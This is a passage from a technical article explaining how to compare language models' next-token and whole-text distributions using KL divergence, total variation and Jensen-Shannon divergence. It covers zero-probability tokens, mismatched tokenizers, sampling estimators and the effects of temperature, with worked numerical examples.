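JS and TV need no constant. JS still measures what one output reveals about its source, and TV still measures how often an observer can guess the source. Lee shows that both depend only on the tokens that the two distributions share. TV equals 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. Here the overlap is 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, so TV is 0.05. But TV does not correct the sampling errors that produced the zeros. Meister and colleagues found that samples of 30 draws from the true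 distribution of answers had an average TV of 0.115 from it.

Finally, a researcher can drop every token that either model gives zero probability and rescale the rest. In the example, p becomes 0.632 and 0.368, and its KL from q is only 0.002 nats. This measures how the models differ when both outputs fall in the shared set, but ignores the 5% of respondents who chose C.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) warns against using a softmax to rescale probabilities that are already small. If a model gives "heads" 0.03 and "tails" 0.01, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, but the softmax gives 0.505 and 0.495, which hides the difference.

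### When infinity is the right answer

An infinite KL can be correct. If q can never produce a token, seeing that token once proves that q was not the source, so the evidence against q is unlimited. Similarly, a code designed for q has no codeword for the token, so it can't encode any message containing it. Suppose a developer has blocked some tokens and wants to know whether the filtered model can replace the original in every case. An infinite KL correctly indicates that it can't. Giving the blocked tokens a small minimum probability would imply that the filtered model still sometimes produces them.

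An infinite KL is defensible when the zero is real, such as when a filter removes the token. When the zero comes from a small sample or from rounding, the true KL may be finite, and the infinite value comes from how the data was collected rather than from the model.

KL is infinite whether the missing token has a probability of 0.05 or one in a billion, so even a correct infinity doesn't show how often the problem occurs. An estimate from samples can also miss the problem entirely if the token is never sampled, as can happen with change B. For a real zero, the most informative report gives the missing mass (here 0.05) and the KL among the remaining tokens (here 0.002 nats).

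### Models with different tokenizers

Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models both continue "Tomorrow it will be" with "sunny" 70% of the time, but the first has a single token for the word and the second writes "sun" and then "ny". If a researcher compares their next-token distributions and assigns zero probability to any token missing from a model's vocabulary, KL is infinite in both directions and TV is at least 0.70, even if the two models write the same texts equally often.

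When two models have different vocabularies, no smoothing constant can make their token distributions comparable, because the tokens describe different events. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens doesn't help either. Both vocabularies may contain "sun", but if the second has no token for "sunny", its probability for "sun" includes the cases where the word turns out to be "sunny". Amini and colleagues define the KL between language models only for models over a common alphabet. The obvious common alphabet is characters, or the bytes that encode them.

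The end of the prompt can cause similar trouble. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 gave "one" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowered this to 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so it had rarely seen a separate space followed by "one". A prompt may end at a natural boundary for one tokenizer but not for another, and part of the measured difference between the models then comes from the prompt.

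### Converting tokens to bytes

To get the probability of the next byte, a program adds up the probabilities of all tokens that start with it. The probabilities of later bytes are harder to compute because the same text can come from many different token sequences. GPT-2 can produce "Hello, world" as 78 different token sequences, although it puts most of the probability on the standard one.

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a method that uses little compute and keeps only the tokens that match the text so far. Suppose a model has written "Tiram" and the next token could be "is", "isu" or "isk". To predict the byte after "Tiramis", the method uses "isu" and "isk". It ignores "is", which has a probability of 0.125 in this example, because predicting what follows "is" would take another run of the model. The first byte is therefore exact, but later ones are approximate. Making every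 byte exact can take an unmanageable number of extra runs on long texts.

Vieira and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. For GPT-2 and "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the text. But one sequence holds 98% of the probability, so their faster version keeps only the most likely sequences at each step. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. They tested it on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, measuring error as the Jensen-Shannon distance from a version that kept up to 128 groups of sequences. The error leveled off once they kept about eight groups.

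*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts only the sequences that the tokenizer itself would produce. This leaves a single valid split for all of the text except near the end, where a few alternatives remain.

| Method | Average tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization, no conversion | 23.5 |
| Hayase and colleagues | 24.2 |
| Best earlier exact method, with caching | 25.6 |
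| All matching sequences | 2 × 10³⁰ |

The extra 0.7 tokens recur at every byte when a program works through a text byte by byte. The method works with byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, and is exact except that it leaves out any probability the model gives to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. Vieira and colleagues include those sequences, so the two methods can give slightly different distributions for the same model. Hayase and colleagues expect the differences between exact methods to be insignificant in practice, but using the same method for both models keeps those differences out of the comparison.

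Models can also be converted to a common unit other than bytes. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) suggests using the largest set of tokens that all the models share, which would take fewer steps. If tokens average four bytes, a byte-level method takes four steps for each step of a token-level one. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends conversion to whole words and from DNA to amino acids, but for bytes the specialized method of Vieira and colleagues is faster and about as accurate.

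A next-byte divergence covers a smaller step than a next-token one, so the two are not comparable. If one model gives most of its probability to "sunny" and the other to "snowy", both may still give probability 1 to "s" as the next byte. Their next-byte divergence is then zero, and the difference appears only at the second byte.

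## From one token to whole texts

A next-token divergence compares two models at a single point in a text. Over a long answer, small differences at each token can build up into a large one. KL divergences add up across tokens, but TV distances and JS divergences do not.

### The chain rule for KL

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for a text y is a sum over positions:

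ln( p(y) / q(y) ) = Σₜ ln( p(yₜ | cₜ) / q(yₜ | cₜ) )

Here yₜ is the token at position t, counting the end token as the last one, and the context cₜ is everything before that position. The sequence KL is the average of the left side over texts that p writes. On the right side, take one position and one context at a time. Averaging over p's choice of the next token gives the next-token KL in that context. Averaging over the contexts that p produces and adding up the positions then gives the chain rule:

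KL(p||q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(·|cₜ) || q(·|cₜ) ) ]

E is the average over texts sampled from p, and positions after the end of a text count as zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the rule this way in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They study training setups in which one program generates texts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities.

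In the weather example, the KL at the first token was 0.085 nats. Suppose the two models then continue identically after "cloudy" and "windy", but the KL at the second token is 0.10 nats after "sunny". The first model writes "sunny" 70% of the time, so the second position adds 0.07 nats, for a total of 0.155 nats.

The contexts have to be sampled from p, the model in the first argument of KL(p||q). Computing KL(p||q) at each token of texts sampled from q does not give the sequence KL in either direction.

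### TV and JS over whole texts

The per-token TVs give only an upper bound on the sequence TV. Suppose each model generates a text, with their tokens paired to match as often as possible. While the two texts agree, the next tokens differ with probability equal to the TV in that context. The probability that the texts ever differ is therefore at most the sum of the expected per-token TVs, and the sequence TV is at most that probability.

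The JS divergence has a chain rule in which the sequence JS, the information a whole text gives about which model produced it, is the sum of the information each token adds. After the first token, an observer no longer considers the two models equally likely, so each later term is a next-token JS divergence that weights the models unequally, depending on the text so far. Unequal weights make a token at most about 6% more informative than equal weights do. The sequence JS is therefore at most about 1.06 times the sum of the expected equal-weight per-token JS divergences, with contexts drawn equally often from both models.

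These limits can be far from the true values. Suppose each symbol in a text is either A or B. At every step, p gives A a probability of 0.50 and q gives it 0.51, whatever came before.

| Length in tokens | KL(p‖q) | TV | JS | Sum of per-token TVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.024 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 50 |
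| 50,000 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 500 |

KL grows in proportion to the length of the text. TV grows roughly with the square root of the length at first, then levels off below 1, and JS levels off below 0.693. From 500 tokens on, the sum of the per-token TVs exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the TV of the whole text, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Why a sequence TV needs a stated length

In 500 tokens, p produces 250 As on average and q produces 255. The count typically varies by about 11 from text to text, so the best guess about whether p or q produced a given text is right only 59% of the time. In 50,000 tokens, the averages are 25,000 and 25,500, but the count typically varies by only about 112, so the best guess is right almost 99% of the time.

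The next-token probabilities are the same in both cases, so a TV of 0.18 and a TV of 0.97 can describe the same pair of models, and neither means much without the text length. Price and colleagues also saw TV rise with length when they compared two programs serving the same model, and they recommend reporting the length with every value.

Length also affects how well TV separates different pairs of models. Suppose a second pair has ten times the KL per token, or 0.002 nats. At 500 tokens its TV is about 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the first pair. At 50,000 tokens both TVs are close to 1, although the KL is 10 nats for the first pair and 100 for the second.

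Extra tokens never lower the sequence TV, because an observer can always ignore them, but they don't always raise it. If two models have a TV of 0.01 at the first token and behave identically afterwards, the sequence TV is 0.01 at any length.

At the other extreme, suppose q writes a particular token 1% of the time and p never does, while the two models otherwise agree. The TV per token is again 0.01, but a single appearance of the token identifies q as the source. Because q writes it at least once in 99.3% of 500-token texts, the sequence TV is 0.993 instead of 0.18. The average per-token TV therefore does not determine the sequence TV.

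The chain rule gives a tighter bound on the sequence TV than adding up per-token TVs when the differences are small and evenly spread. By Pinsker's inequality, the sequence TV is at most the square root of half the sequence KL. Li and colleagues consider a 4,096-token text with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The sequence KL is then at most 0.41 nats and the TV at most 0.45. Adding up per-token TVs of 0.005, another of their example values, gives a bound of 20.

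*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) applies the chain rule to the diversity of a model's answers, measured by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. Two models can differ in this chance by at most the square root of the sequence KL. Since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, the bound is useful only when the sequence KL is below 1 nat. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer reaches 1 nat.

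The sequence KL can also be small when two models differ greatly in a rare context. If the per-token KL is 1 nat after a phrase that appears in one out of 10,000 texts sampled from p, and zero everywhere else, the sequence KL is only 0.0001 nats. Li and colleagues therefore check the largest per-token KL in each text as well as the average. In training runs on mathematics problems, a loose limit on either value alone did not keep training stable, but the same two limits together did. Longer texts are also more likely to exceed a limit on the largest value, because they have more tokens.

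### Three quantities with one name

"The KL divergence between two language models" can mean the average per-token KL on a fixed corpus, the same average on texts generated by one of the models, or the sequence KL.

A corpus average is easy to repeat because every model gets the same contexts and nobody has to generate text. But the models might never generate such contexts themselves, and the corpus may miss the situations in which they differ. For example, if developers fine-tune a model to write positive film reviews, an average over tax documents may barely reflect the change.

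An own-text average uses contexts sampled from p. If every token counts equally, multiplying this average by the expected number of tokens in a text, including the end token, gives the sequence KL. Averaging within each text first gives a different result. Suppose half of p's texts have 10 tokens with a KL of 0.10 each, and the other half have 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.01 each. The totals are 1 and 10 nats, so the sequence KL is 5.5. The average of the two per-text averages is 0.055, and multiplying it by the mean length of 505 gives 27.8, about five times the correct value. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, distinguishes the sum over a message's tokens from the average over them.

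Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used a different formula to estimate KL from a corpus in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. Many models scored the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the difference in log-probability on every passage, took half the variance of these differences as an estimate of KL, and divided it by the average passage length, 972 bytes. The method needs only one log-probability per passage from each model, so it works across tokenizers, but it gives the same value in both directions.

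| Comparison | Typical value in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model trained with different random seeds | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 |

These values are useful for comparison with one another, but they are hard to interpret as ordinary per-token KLs. At four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token. A KL of that size on the original model's own texts would more than triple the quantized copy's perplexity, whereas 8-bit quantization usually changes perplexity very little. The value may be this high because a few passages with very large differences can account for most of a variance. Kishino and colleagues also compared training checkpoints of one model on a new set of passages from the same collection, and the new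 KL values had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. They did not test other kinds of text.

Even the smallest value in the table would bring TV close to its maximum of 1. Taken at face value, 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 67 nats over a 972-byte passage, so an observer could almost always tell from a single passage which of the two training runs produced it.

### Estimating KL from sampled texts

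A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, so nobody can compute a sequence divergence by summing over all of them. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact methods exist for some simple automata, but that we should not expect them for neural language models. Researchers therefore estimate the divergence from a sample of texts.

The plain Monte Carlo method samples texts from p, computes ln(p(y)/q(y)) for each, and averages the results. It is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true KL over many repetitions. But the log ratio of a single text can be far from the average and is often negative. In the two-symbol example with 500 tokens, the true KL is 0.10 and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.45. A single text gives a negative estimate 41% of the time, and reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,000 texts.

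Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes two alternatives that are never negative. One averages half the square of the log ratio, which is slightly biased. The other, now common in software for training language models, uses the ratio r = q(y)/p(y) and averages

(r − 1) − ln r

The term −ln r is the plain estimate. The term r − 1 averages to zero over texts from p, so adding it leaves the expected value unchanged. It tends to be high when −ln r is low, which cancels some of the noise. The sum is never negative because ln r is never greater than r − 1.

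Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions, first close together and then further apart. The table gives the bias and standard deviation for a single sample as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
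| (r − 1) − ln r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The non-negative estimator's advantage shrinks as the distributions move apart and eventually reverses. If a text is rare under p but common under q, r can be enormous for that text. For two normal distributions with a KL of 6.76 nats, the plain estimate has a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with about 860 for the non-negative one.

The estimator also requires p to assign nonzero probability to every text that q does. If q puts 5% of its probability on texts to which p assigns zero, r averages 0.95 instead of 1, so the estimate is too low by 0.05 nats on average.

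Applying the formula to each token and adding up the results avoids many of the extreme ratios, since the ratio for one token is usually much closer to 1 than the ratio for a whole text. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* function does this. According to its documentation, the tokens must come from the model in the first argument. On any other text, such as a fixed corpus, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL.

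### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that follows directly from the chain rule. The program again samples texts from p, but at each position it computes the exact next-token KL by summing over the whole vocabulary. It adds these values along each text and averages the totals over texts. The estimator is named after the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which concerns replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Here, the average log ratio over all possible next tokens replaces the log ratio of the sampled token.

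The estimator is unbiased and never negative. It requires the full next-token distributions of both models, which anyone running the models can obtain. In the two-symbol example, the exact KL is the same at every step, so one text gives the sequence KL of 0.10 without error.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on their GPT-2 model that writes positive film reviews, measuring its KL from an earlier version that writes reviews of all kinds. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each prompt from the positive-review model. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation for one, five and ten texts per prompt.

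| Estimator | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| (r − 1) − ln r, on whole texts | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Same, with a tuned weight on r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs about half as many texts for the same precision. The non-negative estimator did much worse than the plain one. This is because the new model rarely writes negative reviews, which the earlier version often wrote, and r is huge whenever one appears. The problem was greatest for neutral and negative prompts.

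Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability, but rare texts could also explain it. The average of r is 1 only if the sample includes the few texts for which r is very large. Without them, the estimate can be up to 1 nat too low, and here it was 0.48 nats too low.

They also state that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator never has a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. Their proof treats the positions as independent, so the claim holds at each position but not always for the sum. Suppose p generates either "A x" or "B y", each half the time. The other model, q, starts with A 25% of the time and always continues with x. It starts with B 75% of the time and then continues with y a third of the time. Each text has probability 0.50 under p and 0.25 under q, so plain Monte Carlo gives the exact KL of 0.69 every time. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.14 for the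 first text and 1.24 for the second. In real models, differences between positions probably rarely cancel this exactly, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had the lowest standard deviation in the GPT-2 experiment.

### Estimating TV and JS

TV has no chain rule, so its estimators use the probabilities of whole texts. Price and colleagues sample texts y from p and average 1 − q(y)/p(y), counting negative values as zero. This works because TV equals the sum of p(y) − q(y) over all texts where p(y) is greater than q(y).

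In the two-symbol example, a 500-token text with 240 As is 1.65 times as likely under p as under q, and it contributes 0.39. A text with 260 As is more likely under q and contributes zero. A text with zero probability under q contributes 1, so support mismatch is not a problem.

Because every contribution lies between 0 and 1, averaging over 738 texts gives an estimate within 0.05 of the true TV at least 95% of the time, whatever the models, vocabulary or text length. No fixed number of texts guarantees this accuracy for KL, because a rare text can have an arbitrarily large log ratio.

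The guarantee assumes exact probabilities. If one model's probabilities have independent random errors of 1% at each token, the errors build up over 500 tokens, and a model compared with itself appears to have a TV of about 0.09. Price and colleagues reduce this error by scoring the same text several times and averaging the probabilities.

A bounded estimate of JS needs texts from both models in equal numbers. For each text, the program computes the probability that p wrote it, given even odds beforehand:

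w = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

The text then contributes

ln 2 + w ln w + (1 − w) ln(1 − w)

This quantity measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about which model wrote it. It is zero when both models are equally likely to have written the text, and ln 2 when only one of them could have. Sampling from p alone would not be enough, because it would miss texts that only q can write, and correcting for texts that p rarely writes would bring back the unbounded ratio q(y)/p(y).

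The same texts also give an estimate of TV. Price and colleagues show that TV is the average of |p(y) − q(y)| / (p(y) + q(y)) over texts from both models. For the two-symbol example with 500 tokens, the estimators differ considerably in how much a single text's result varies:

| Estimator | True value | Standard deviation for one text |
|---|---|---|
| KL, plain Monte Carlo | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| KL, (r − 1) − ln r on whole texts | 0.10 | 0.15 |
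| KL, Rao-Blackwellized | 0.10 | 0 |
| TV, texts from p | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| TV, texts from both models | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| JS, texts from both models | 0.024 | 0.03 |

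## How temperature changes the comparison

The examples so far applied the softmax to each model's unmodified logits. Programs that generate text usually divide the logits by a temperature first, which changes both distributions and every divergence between them. Raising the temperature can increase or decrease a divergence. It may lower KL while raising TV, and it may change which of two pairs of models is closer.

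### What dividing by T does

At temperature T, token i has the probability

p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines temperature this way. Anyone who has a model's complete next-token log-probabilities can therefore compute the distribution at another temperature without running the model again.

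In the weather example, setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The first model then gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, and the second gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. TV rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and KL(p||q) rises from 0.085 to 0.173 nats, although neither model has changed.

Doubling T halves the difference between any two logits. It never changes their order, so the likeliest token stays the same at every temperature.

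### Two models and two tokens

With only two possible tokens, the gap between their logits determines the distribution at a given temperature. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by g, the first token has probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)) at temperature T. Suppose g is 4 in model p and 1 in model q. At T = 1, the first token then has probability 0.98 under p and 0.73 under q.

| T | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | JS | TV |
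|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.589 | 0.042 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.512 | 0.075 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.219 | 0.046 | 0.258 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.074 |

Between T = 1 and T = 2, KL(p||q) falls from 0.241 to 0.168 while TV rises from 0.251 to 0.258. The first token's probability drops from 0.982 to 0.881 in p and from 0.731 to 0.622 in q, so the difference between p and q hardly changes. KL falls because it is more sensitive to a difference when one of the probabilities is near zero, and the higher temperature raises p's probability for the second token from 0.018 to 0.119. Temperature can also move KL(p||q) and KL(q||p) in opposite directions. Between T = 0.5 and T = 1, KL(p||q) nearly doubles while KL(q||p) falls.

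Now suppose the gaps are 1 and −1, so the models prefer different tokens. Both directions of KL give the same value because the example is symmetric.

| T | KL | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.693 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.328 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.111 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.030 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.050 |

TV is much larger for this second pair than for the first at T = 1 (0.462 against 0.251), but slightly smaller at T = 2 (0.245 against 0.258). A ranking by divergence therefore holds only for the temperature used to compute it.

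### The limits at high and low temperature

When T is much larger than the differences between logits, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. Each probability is then close to 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, plus a small correction proportional to 1/T. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' logits for token i. The measures become

TV ≈ mean|dᵢ − d̄| / (2T)

KL ≈ Var(d) / (2T²)

JS ≈ Var(d) / (8T²)

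Here d̄, the mean and the variance count every token in the vocabulary equally. All three measures go to zero as T grows, TV as 1/T and the other two as 1/T². For gaps of 4 and 1 at T = 10, the formulas give a TV of 0.075 and a KL of 0.0113, close to the exact values of 0.074 and 0.0110. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, almost all are tokens that neither model would normally produce, so a comparison at a very high temperature mostly measures disagreement about those tokens.

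At low temperature T, each model's probability concentrates on its top token. A token whose logit is g lower has exp(−g/T) times the top token's probability, and this factor goes to zero as T does. If both models have the same top token, all three measures go to zero, including KL, because its log ratios grow only as 1/T while the probabilities that multiply them shrink exponentially.

If p and q have different top tokens, lowering the temperature concentrates them on separate tokens, so TV approaches 1 and JS approaches ln 2. At low temperatures, almost all of p's outputs are its top token, and KL(p||q) is close to g/T, where g is q's top logit minus q's logit for p's top token. In the second example g is 1, so KL is about 10 at T = 0.1 and infinite at T = 0.

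Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, corresponds to T = 0. It hides any difference that doesn't change the top token. For example, the models with gaps of 4 and 1 give identical greedy output, although their TV at T = 1 is 0.25. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a tiny difference. Models with gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 have a TV of only 0.005 at T = 1, but their greedy outputs always differ.

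### Averages over real text

Two real models agree on the top token in some contexts and disagree in others, so an average over many positions includes both cases. As the temperature T approaches zero, the average TV approaches the share of positions where the top tokens differ. The average KL grows as 1/T if the top tokens differ at even one position.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared open models with compressed or otherwise altered copies of themselves. For 42 combinations of model and text, Felicio divided the logits of both versions by the same temperature and compared the average TV with the share of positions where the top token had changed, which does not depend on temperature. The median ratio of that share to TV was 1.01 at T = 0.25, 1.07 at T = 1 and 1.11 at T = 2, so raising the temperature eightfold typically lowered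 TV by only about a tenth. TV was less stable for some combinations, with ratios at T = 2 ranging from 0.82 to 1.63.

KL was far more sensitive to temperature in *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026), which compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with quantized copies on the same contexts at three temperatures. For a 4-bit copy with truncated sampling switched off, KL(original||copy) was 0.172 nats at T = 1, 0.264 at 0.6 and 0.488 at 0.3. Multiplying each value by its temperature gives 0.172, 0.158 and 0.146, so KL was already growing nearly in proportion to 1/T at ordinary settings.

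A 3-bit copy changed the top token at 17% of positions. Those positions account for most of the KL, especially at low temperatures:

| T | KL where the top token stayed the same | KL where it changed | Share of total KL from changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 12.66 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 7.01 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 3.55 | 70% |

These numbers are large partly because of the method. Truncated sampling removed tokens from both distributions, so Athmaram and colleagues mixed in a uniform distribution with a small weight to keep KL finite. At T = 0.6, reducing that weight from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raised the copy's overall KL from 1.34 to 1.79. The 4-bit figures avoid this problem because the copy kept every token.

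Results from speculative decoding also suggest that TV changes little with temperature. Under the standard acceptance rule, the target model accepts a draft token with probability 1 − TV. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) reports that the number of tokens accepted under this rule stayed fairly stable as the temperature rose, but fell sharply under a rule that accepts a draft token only when the target model samples the same token.

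Temperature scaling can also make a model's output distribution diverge from its own unscaled distribution. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's next-token distributions before and after scaling as it answered 500 creative prompts at T = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. They took the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the probability before scaling. After scaling, this set held 98% at T = 0.8 but only 87% at T = 1.5, where the text became incoherent.

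The drop was probably much larger than the calculated figure. The calculation used only the 200 most likely tokens at each position, and 88% of the tokens the model produced at T = 1.5 were outside those 200.

### Locating sudden changes

A divergence can also show the temperatures at which a model's behaviour changes fastest. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, using methods that physicists use to find phase transitions, such as the boiling of water. For each point on a grid of temperatures, they averaged the output distributions at the five settings just below it and at the five just above, then measured the divergence between the two averages, which peaks where the distribution changes rapidly.

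Arnold and colleagues considered TV and JS, but mostly used a related measure that averages how confidently an ideal observer assigns a text to the correct side of a given temperature. They sampled 20,480 ten-token continuations of one prompt at each temperature from Pythia 70M, a very small open model. The divergence peaked near T = 0.02 and again near T = 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two and random above the second.

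These peaks need not reflect anything as dramatic as boiling. For small temperature steps, the divergence is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. For two tokens with a logit gap of g, this equals

g² p(1 − p) / T⁴

For two tokens whose logits differ by g, the Fisher information with respect to temperature has a single peak near T = 0.24g. A gap of 2 puts the peak at about 0.5, and a near-tie with a gap of 0.08 puts it at about 0.02. Ordinary competition between a few tokens could therefore produce both of the peaks that Arnold and colleagues report. They suggest that "crossover" may be a better term than "phase transition" for the higher-temperature peak, since they also saw it in a simple model that draws words by overall frequency and ignores context. The temperatures of the peaks depended strongly on the prompt.

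They also found that lowering the temperature to near zero could make the generated texts less probable under the model's own T = 1 distribution. This can happen because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a two-word text with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A is followed by one of ten about equally likely words, while B is always followed by the same word. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability about 0.06, although the text starting with B has probability 0.40. Raising whole-text probabilities to the power 1/T would favour B, so the shortcut for next-token distributions doesn't work for sequence distributions.

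Later work has not settled on a common transition temperature. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) measured repetition and found that text from two models changed from periodic to non-periodic near T = 0.8. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) found no apparent critical temperature in an artificial language with a known structure.

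### Which temperature to use

Training fits a model's probabilities to text at T = 1, so a comparison at T = 1 shows how far apart the two models' learned distributions are. This makes it the natural choice for published values that others will want to reproduce. It is also a sensible starting point for comparisons with human text, where only one side has a temperature. *SOL* (2026) used text embeddings to measure the distance between GPT-2-large's samples and web pages. With one embedding model, the distance was 2.90 at T = 0.7, 0.99 at T = 1 and 1.36 at T = 1.3. The distance was lowest at T = 1 for two of the four embedding models and at T = 0.9 for the other two.

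A comparison meant to reflect what users will notice should use the deployed temperature, with each model at its own setting if they differ. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that acceptance depends on the overlap of the two distributions at the sampling temperature, so comparisons for speculative decoding should use that temperature too. The 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B solved 15% of a set of mathematics problems at T = 0.3, 30% at 0.6 and 50% at 1.0, while the original stayed near 95%. The copy often fell into repetition at low temperatures, so a comparison at T = 1 alone would have understated the damage at the recommended setting of 0.6.

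A third option is to rescale one model until it is as sharp as the other, then measure the remaining divergence. This tests whether the models differ in anything besides confidence. The models with gaps of 4 and 1 don't, because every divergence between them is zero when p runs at T = 4 and q at T = 1. One way to match sharpness is to give both models the same entropy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that among distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling yields the one closest to the original in KL divergence.

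Matching the copy's entropy to the original's does not necessarily minimise the divergence between them. The 3-bit copy at T = 0.6 had the same average entropy as the original at T = 0.74, which suggests cooling the copy to match the original at 0.6. Athmaram and colleagues searched for the settings that brought the copy closest to the original at 0.6, and the best temperature depended on the measure: 1.13 for KL(original||copy), 0.67 for JS, and 0.15, the lowest value they allowed, for KL(copy||original). Using T = 1.13 with truncation switched off cut KL(original||copy) by 73% but raised KL(copy||original) by 40%, TV by 20% and JS by 9%.

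Heating the copy lowers the first measure because, at positions where the copy has the wrong top token, only a higher temperature gives probability back to the original's top token. The same happens at T = 1 when the logit gap is 1 for p and −1 for q. Heating q until both tokens are equally likely cuts KL(p||q) from 0.462 to 0.111, even though q still doesn't rank p's top token first. A fall in KL after rescaling therefore doesn't prove that the models differed only in sharpness. It helps to report the fitted temperature, the remaining divergence and the share of positions where the top tokens differ.

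### Log-probabilities before or after temperature

A researcher who reads log-probabilities from a program needs to know whether the program has already applied the temperature. In the example with a gap of 4, the top token's log-probability is −0.018 before scaling and −0.127 after scaling with T = 2. If one program reports unscaled values and another reports scaled ones, a model compared with itself appears to have a TV of 0.10 and a KL of 0.073 nats.

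vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can report either kind. An answer in its forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate* explains that the current engine, V1, computes log-probabilities from the raw output, so the temperature setting doesn't affect them. The answer adds that values after temperature are planned but not yet available. A code change submitted to vLLM provides them through the "processed_logprobs" option of a setting called "logprobs_mode". They include temperature and truncation, which reinforcement learning may require.

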